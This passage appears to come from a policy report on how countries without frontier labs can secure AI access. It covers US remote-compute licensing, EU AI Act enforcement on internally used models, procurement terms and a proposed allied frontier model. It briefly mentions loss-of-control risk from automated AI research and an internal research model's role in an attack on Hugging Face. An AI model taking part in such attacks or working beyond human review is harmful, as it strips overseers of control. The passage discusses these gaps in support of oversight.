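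The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a Malaysian data centre starts renting more than the permitted amount of computing power to a Chinese customer, it needs a licence from Washington, even though it owns the chips. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days to get one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), and VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. A licence is also needed when someone uses the computing power to train or supply models for these customers, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

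Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence. US-owned companies are exempt if monthly reports are filed on the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian company can. Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

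The rule's main target was China, and it seems likely to slow at least one Chinese developer. Moonshot, a Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign providers. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that Moonshot expects the usual gap between major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The same person estimated that the next major model, Kimi K4, could be delayed until around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has also dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information.

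These forecasts are for the worst case and come from an unnamed source. Washington will consider licences case by case. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" in showing whether China's own chips can handle long training runs.

Buyer countries have a stake in the outcome because Chinese developers supply many of the open-weight models those countries could use if American companies cut them off. A longer gap between releases would weaken that fallback. Even if each new Kimi model matched the best American model on the day of its release, the frontier would be 1.8 times as capable six months later and 3.3 times as capable after a year, assuming capability doubles every seven months.

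### Why buyers could still gain

Buyers may care more about the price of useful AI than about how far behind the frontier they are, and that price is falling fast. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If it falls at a steady rate, a country six months behind would pay a little over a quarter of what the first users paid for the same ability.

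Sometimes prices fall much faster. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question for a model to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents. A school system that could not have afforded such a model for every pupil in 2025 might now be able to. If automated research keeps finding cheaper ways to run AI, buyers will benefit without having paid for the research. Falling prices help buyers less when a competitor or attacker has a newer model.

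Open-weight models offer buyers low prices. They also offer more security, because no foreign government can switch off a copy that runs on the buyer's own chips. Chatham House considers relying on foreign open models significantly better than relying on closed ones, though buyers can still become dependent on them. A buyer can keep an old model but has no guarantee of getting the next one.

Open-weight models trail the frontier by months, and the gap may grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites Mozilla's estimate of three to six months in September, and an Epoch AI comparison that put one Chinese model six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It suggests the gap could reach nine months as American companies make distillation harder and chips become scarcer. On one broad index, the leading Chinese model scored 47 and Claude Fable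 5.2 scored 65. So open-weight models are a real alternative for most purposes, but several forces that kept them close to the frontier are weakening.

Most of the benefit of AI may come from using it. Song and colleagues argue that wide use across the economy and public services will bring many countries far greater returns than trying to train the most advanced models. This fits Narayanan's history of electric factories, whose owners gained little until they had rearranged the work. If a health service needs five years to reorganise its records and train its staff, getting the best model six months late matters little. A country that reorganises quickly could gain more from an older model than a slower country gains from the newest.

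Song and colleagues still advise governments to make access to the frontier a priority. In the foreword to their paper, Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, calls failure to access and apply the best systems one of the greatest threats to sovereignty. An older model is good enough for many offices, but an army or a power company may need one as good as its attackers have.

Automation could also let small countries build models they couldn't build before. In Anthropic's experiment with automated safety researchers, 800 hours of agents' work cost about $18,000 in compute, or $22.50 an hour. Suppose a small country has 20 specialists who want to adapt an open-weight model to its language and medical records. If an hour of an agent's work were as useful as an hour of an engineer's, about $8.4 million a year would buy the work of 180 more engineers, which is more than most small countries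 could recruit at any salary.

The estimate is generous, because Anthropic's agents worked on a problem with a clear score. A frontier developer could also multiply its workforce, and it would have far more chips for experiments. The small country would probably not catch up, but it could get a medical model that no foreign company had thought worth making.

Some countries other than the United States and China already build respectable models. South Korea produced eight of the models that Epoch AI listed as notable in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, according to Korean government figures cited by Brookings. Korea's models are not as good as the best American and Chinese ones, but its developers had far fewer resources.

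How much independence machine researchers gave a country would depend on where they ran. If the country rented them from an American company, another order like the one in June could stop its project overnight. Agents running an open-weight model on the country's own chips would be less capable but could keep working.

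## What buyer countries can do

A buyer country has no frontier laboratory to regulate, but developers want to sell to its people, and it may have energy, land, specialised equipment or expert testers that they need. Its government can set conditions for selling there, write them into its own contracts, bargain for access, join allies in building a frontier model, or press for international rules. The European Union has done the most to set conditions for selling in its market.

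### What EU law requires of a foreign developer

The EU's AI Act covers companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026). The office can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, while California's law allows at most $1 million per violation.

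Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include loss of control. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet these duties. Its drafters expected the systemic-risk section to concern only about 5 to 15 companies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral have signed the code, but Meta has not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

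The code deals with AI research automation more directly than the California and New York laws. It lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, and its description of loss of control includes AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI. A company that signs may continue to develop or use a model only if it has determined the risks are acceptable. Before release, it must send the AI Office a report that covers how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The report must also outline how the company plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

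However, the code lets each company define its own risk levels and decide what is acceptable. It sets no limit on how much research AI may do and does not say how much of that research people must review. The report is due before a model goes on sale, which may be months after the company began using the model for research.

### Whether the law covers a model that stays inside the company

Suppose an American company uses model A for six months to build model B, then sells only B in Europe. The EU AI Act clearly covers B. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary, examines the arguments for and against the Act also covering A, and treats the question as open.

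There are three main arguments for covering A:

- The Act applies when a company supplies an AI system for its "own use in the Union". If engineers in a Dublin office use A, that could be enough.
- It also applies to systems abroad whose output someone uses in the EU. A could qualify if it ran in California but the company sent its research results to Dublin.
- A model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Research agents are systems of this kind, because they combine a model with tools and permissions. Pistillo finds this more persuasive than stretching the phrase "placing on the market" to cover internal use by itself.

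But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The Act also exempts AI built and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this second exemption is narrow and does not protect research aimed at a product. An agent that only studies how neural networks work might be exempt, while one that makes the next commercial model cheaper to train would not be. The two are hard to separate, though, because the results of the first project could also end up in a commercial model.

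The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that using a model internally can count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to providing a product or service to others, or affects people's rights in the EU. If A did most of the work of building B, it might meet the first condition. The company could reply that its customers are buying B and that A was only a tool for making it.

The question became more pressing after the attack on Hugging Face. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that, according to OpenAI's own report, a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the attack. The Commission had said that its AI Office would clarify companies' duties during development, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines contain no significant explanation, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope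 of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

Even on a broad reading, the Act applies only where there is some connection to the EU. If the company kept A's users and research results in California, the EU would have little basis for regulating A until B entered the European market. EU legislators could avoid this problem by requiring anyone who wants to sell B in Europe to report on every model that did substantial work on it, including models that were never for sale. The report would still come after the research, but the company would know from the start that it had to keep records.

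### How far enforcement can reach

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) to 29 August. In one set, the Office asked about security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Neither set was mainly about research automation, but if a company's answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate its model.

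The EU's evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before enforcement of the AI Act began, or 2.4 for each of 15 developers if divided evenly, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). METR had about that many people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, studying one question with the company's cooperation, and still found much of the evidence hard to interpret. The Commission is adding 38 people to the AI Office, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). It can also interview a company's staff during an investigation.

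Employees can also report violations themselves. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a secure inbox through which engineers, contractors and others connected with a developer can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Someone in California who knew that nobody was reviewing the agents' work could tell the EU without giving their name. The inbox cannot guarantee that an American employer or court would treat that person well if their name became known.

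The EU's strongest sanction, blocking a model, would also hurt European companies. They would lose a product that their foreign competitors could still use, much as they did when Washington cut off Fable 5. A block would put less pressure on a developer that earned most of its money elsewhere or valued its best model mainly for doing research. President Trump has already threatened the EU over digital enforcement. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, he said the EU would pay "a very big price", Soares reported.

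These are reasons to use the power selectively, for example to demand records or delay one risky release. An order to correct a fault, or to stop using a system until the company proves compliance, may also affect it more than a fine would. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects such orders to outnumber large fines in the first year.

### What a purchase contract could demand

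A government that cannot pass a law like the EU's can still decide what it buys. In its contracts, it could ask for some of the information that companies give regulators under the EU code, along with protection against losing the service. The time limits below are suggestions, except the incident deadlines, which come from the code.

| Contract term | What the buyer would gain | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
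| A record of AI's part in building the model, and of which changes to training and testing a named person reviewed | Evidence of whether people still check the work | The company writes the record |
| Independent tests before each major update, including on a version with few safeguards | Time to find faults before the update reaches hospitals or tax offices | Slower updates, and few qualified testers |
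| Notice of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Time to limit the damage | The company must notice the incident first |
| The old version stays available for 12 months after an update | Somewhere to go back to if the new model behaves badly | Running old models uses scarce chips |
| Six months' notice before supply ends, with a refund and help in moving data | Time to change supplier | A government order can override it |

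In the earlier example of the faulty training method, the engineer had approved the change, so the company would have met a contract that required only a record of human review. A better contract would let independent auditors ask the people who approved important changes to explain them, and tell the buyer whether they could. The buyer would not need to see the code, which the company would want to keep secret.

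Clymer and colleagues propose that developers quickly tell their home governments about catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, which would leave out buyer countries. Buyer countries could also use their contracts to require the same warning at the same time, as far as the law of the developer's home country allows.

A contract between a ministry and a company doesn't bind the US government. In June Anthropic had to comply with Washington's order at once, and a promise of six months' notice would not have kept the service running. A buyer therefore needs a substitute as well as a notice period. Chatham House advises that countries using several suppliers set money aside and negotiate with alternatives in advance. It also wants procurement rules that require different companies' systems to work together, because a government that can't move its data has no real choice of supplier.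 A hospital could test an open-weight model on its own computers every few months, so that its staff know which tasks the model can take over.

These terms cost money, and a developer that is short of chips may prefer a customer that asks for less. Small countries could improve their position by agreeing on the same terms and buying together. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works each year, according to Brookings, though only a small part of that is for AI. World Trade Organization rules and EU procurement law limit discrimination against foreign suppliers. Brookings recommends basing joint purchasing on security, performance and reciprocity, criteria that would also be easier to defend than a preference for local companies.

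### Trading assets for access

A country may be able to offer something a developer or its government needs. Chatham House recommends that countries with a rare industrial strength exchange it for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or compute. The clearest example is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. Other countries can offer electricity and sites for data centres, which should become more valuable if AI running in those centres takes over more of researchers' work.

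The United Arab Emirates has aligned with the United States. It used its capital, energy and location to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre project, and to gain access to advanced models. Chatham House sees this as a deliberate choice from a position of strength. But an aligned country may lose access to the rival power's technology, have to adopt its partner's standards, and have few alternatives if the partner's priorities change. Chatham House advises aligned countries to get the conditions for suspending access in writing and to keep enough experts at home to judge foreign systems and prepare an exit.

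A developer can guarantee computing time, but its government can forbid delivery. A stronger agreement would include the US government and specify what notice it must give before a cut-off, which emergencies would justify one, and which hospitals or power companies would keep their service. A president might still break that agreement, so the buyer's best protection is to keep something the other side needs, for example by supplying equipment in stages instead of all at once.

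Views differ on whether countries should threaten to withhold such equipment. Brookings argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use their chip supplies to apply pressure, because doing so would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. It would prefer to make mutual dependence more visible, to give both sides a reason for restraint. A threat is also weaker than it looks, because US export rules apply to some chipmaking equipment that other countries make with American technology.

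Countries that hedge combine American, Chinese and domestic systems to avoid relying on one partner, and build their own where independence matters most. Chatham House names Singapore and Japan as countries with the skills to do this. Hedging costs more than using a single supplier and may make all the suppliers' governments suspicious. Washington may also object to countries organising among themselves. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains that includes the EU, Japan and South Korea. According to Brookings, the draft would rule out membership of "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

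### What an allied frontier model would cost

If no guarantee is reliable, countries can secure a frontier model only by building one. In *The Moonshot*, written just after the June cut-off, Leicht (2026) estimated that this would take a group of allied countries about $500 billion over four years. Leicht presented the figures as rough guesses to show the order of magnitude.

| Item | Estimated cost |
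|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, with secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments and subsidies to keep public support | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up at American companies | $65 billion |
| Buying the useful parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting compute until the data centres are ready | $25 billion |
| Energy and improvements to the grid | $13 billion |
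| Foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

These items total $486 billion to $511 billion. By comparison, the EU is offering up to €10 billion of public money for up to seven large AI computing centres. Leicht expects governments to pay most of the cost at first and to own the resulting company in return. The most likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia, with Britain, Japan and South Korea welcome to join later. If all went well, the project might have a frontier model about two years after its launch.

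The case for spending so much assumes that the best model gives its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, so that a model a few months behind is not enough, and that the United States cannot be relied on to share it. If either assumption is wrong, it would make more sense to buy access or to build models that trail the best at lower cost. Leicht leans towards the cheaper course in practice. He thinks governments will not agree to the project, and says a half-funded version would be a worse response to being cut off than no project at all.

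Even a fully funded project would depend on American chips. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", under which the members would restrict chipmaking machines and materials if Washington stopped selling them chips. Brookings warns against this kind of pressure. Leicht admits that the shield is very risky and would use up influence that could otherwise help the members secure access to American models. The Netherlands, for example, could not promise ASML's machines in exchange for access while threatening to withhold them to protect a rival project.

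The allied project would also add another competitor with reasons to automate AI research. Leicht expects AI agents to make up most of the workforce at a frontier developer in 2027. To speed up its research, the project would first rent agents from American companies and then build its own. Those companies may refuse to help a rival. Because the project would start behind, it would have a strong reason to give its agents as much work as possible.

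Conitzer's game shows when this would make everyone less safe. Suppose that starting self-improvement brings each party a benefit of 1, and that each process does expected damage of 0.4 to everyone. If only the United States and China start, each ends up with 0.2 and the allies with −0.8. If the allies also start, all three end up with −0.2, which is better for the allies but turns the two builders' gain into a loss. If a third process adds no further danger, the allies go from −0.8 to 0.2 and the builders stay at 0.2.

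A joint pause would also become harder to arrange, because three parties would have to check on one another instead of two. But the allies would have their own laboratory to offer in negotiations. As public owners, they could require it to pass comprehension audits and to wait before using a new model for research. These rules should be in the founding agreement, since they would be harder to add once the project was racing to catch up. The rules would conflict with part of Leicht's plan, which keeps government officials away from technical work so that they don't slow it down.

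Brookings prefers a joint effort on AI for factories, hospitals, transport and power grids, where many buyer countries have useful data and strong companies. The effort would also probably cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. It would give members more control over essential services without requiring them to be first to automate AI research, though it would not replace a frontier model.

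### The leaders' call of September 2026

Rule-making costs much less than building a model, but it depends on persuading the builders. On 21 September the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement that he had initiated with Norway's prime minister. It makes three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators.
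- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The published list has 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and India are not on the list, though other leaders can still sign. The group already includes the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and several countries with energy or sites to offer, but it lacks the United States and China, the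 two governments with direct power over the leading developers.

The statement leaves the most difficult choices open. It does not mention AI research automation, though the thresholds in the third request could cover it. It also does not specify whether "deployment" includes internal use. If it means only public release, a model could help build the next one before anyone tests it. The statement asks companies to adopt "mandatory" tests but does not say who would make them mandatory or what should happen if a model fails. It sets no deadlines and does not define how much access is enough or who counts as a qualified evaluator.

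This vagueness probably made it easier to sign, as it did for "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories could still agree on the details among themselves, for example that "deployment" includes internal use for research, and put that definition into their purchase contracts. This would not bind a developer that refused to sell to them, but it would give them a common position in the talks on Britain's Manchester Compact.

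### A large bloc and a small state with good testers

The EU and Singapore both support the call, but they have very different means of acting on it.

| Option | The EU | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for market access | Its strongest option, though it risks losing products and angering Washington | Weak alone, because a developer could give up a small market |
| Purchase contracts | Large public budgets, if member states agree on terms | Quick to adopt, but best done with other buyers |
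| Bargaining | Chipmaking equipment, industry and a large market, but members disagree | Technical skill and a trusted place for testing |
| Joint frontier model | Could lead one, at very high cost and with a risk of speeding up the race | Could contribute money or staff for access, with little control |
| International rules | Can turn common standards into law | Can help to design the tests behind them |

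The EU's best first step would be to use the powers it already has. It could ask the companies that signed the code how they use AI to build their models, clarify whether the Act covers internal use, and hire more people who can judge the answers. This would cost a tiny fraction of what an allied frontier model would cost. Europe would still depend on foreign suppliers, so it would also need fallback systems for essential services.

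Singapore would get more from its AI Safety Institute, which helps to develop evaluation tools and common best practices, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. A recent OpenAI article on safety standards highlighted the institute's work. The institute could measure how well models do AI research, look for faults that pass from one model to the next, and tell hospitals or banks which updates to delay. This takes scarce experts and a good deal of compute, though far less compute than training a frontier model. The weak point is that a developer can leave Singapore out of its pre-release tests, as Anthropic did with Britain's AISI.

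The EU code could help because it requires companies to use qualified independent evaluators for their riskiest models. It considers at least 20 working days suitable for most evaluations. Once a model is on sale, the company cannot delay publication of outside evaluators' findings by more than 30 working days, except in unusual cases. But a company may release a model without outside evaluation beforehand if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators, so a shortage of them weakens the requirement.

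If the EU recognised Singapore's institute as a qualified evaluator, companies would find it harder to claim that no suitable evaluator was available. Singapore's testers could see models that their own government has no power to demand, and the EU would gain expertise it lacks. The two would need to agree on what Singapore may do with the findings, because a hospital in Singapore could not act on a warning that only EU officials were allowed to read.
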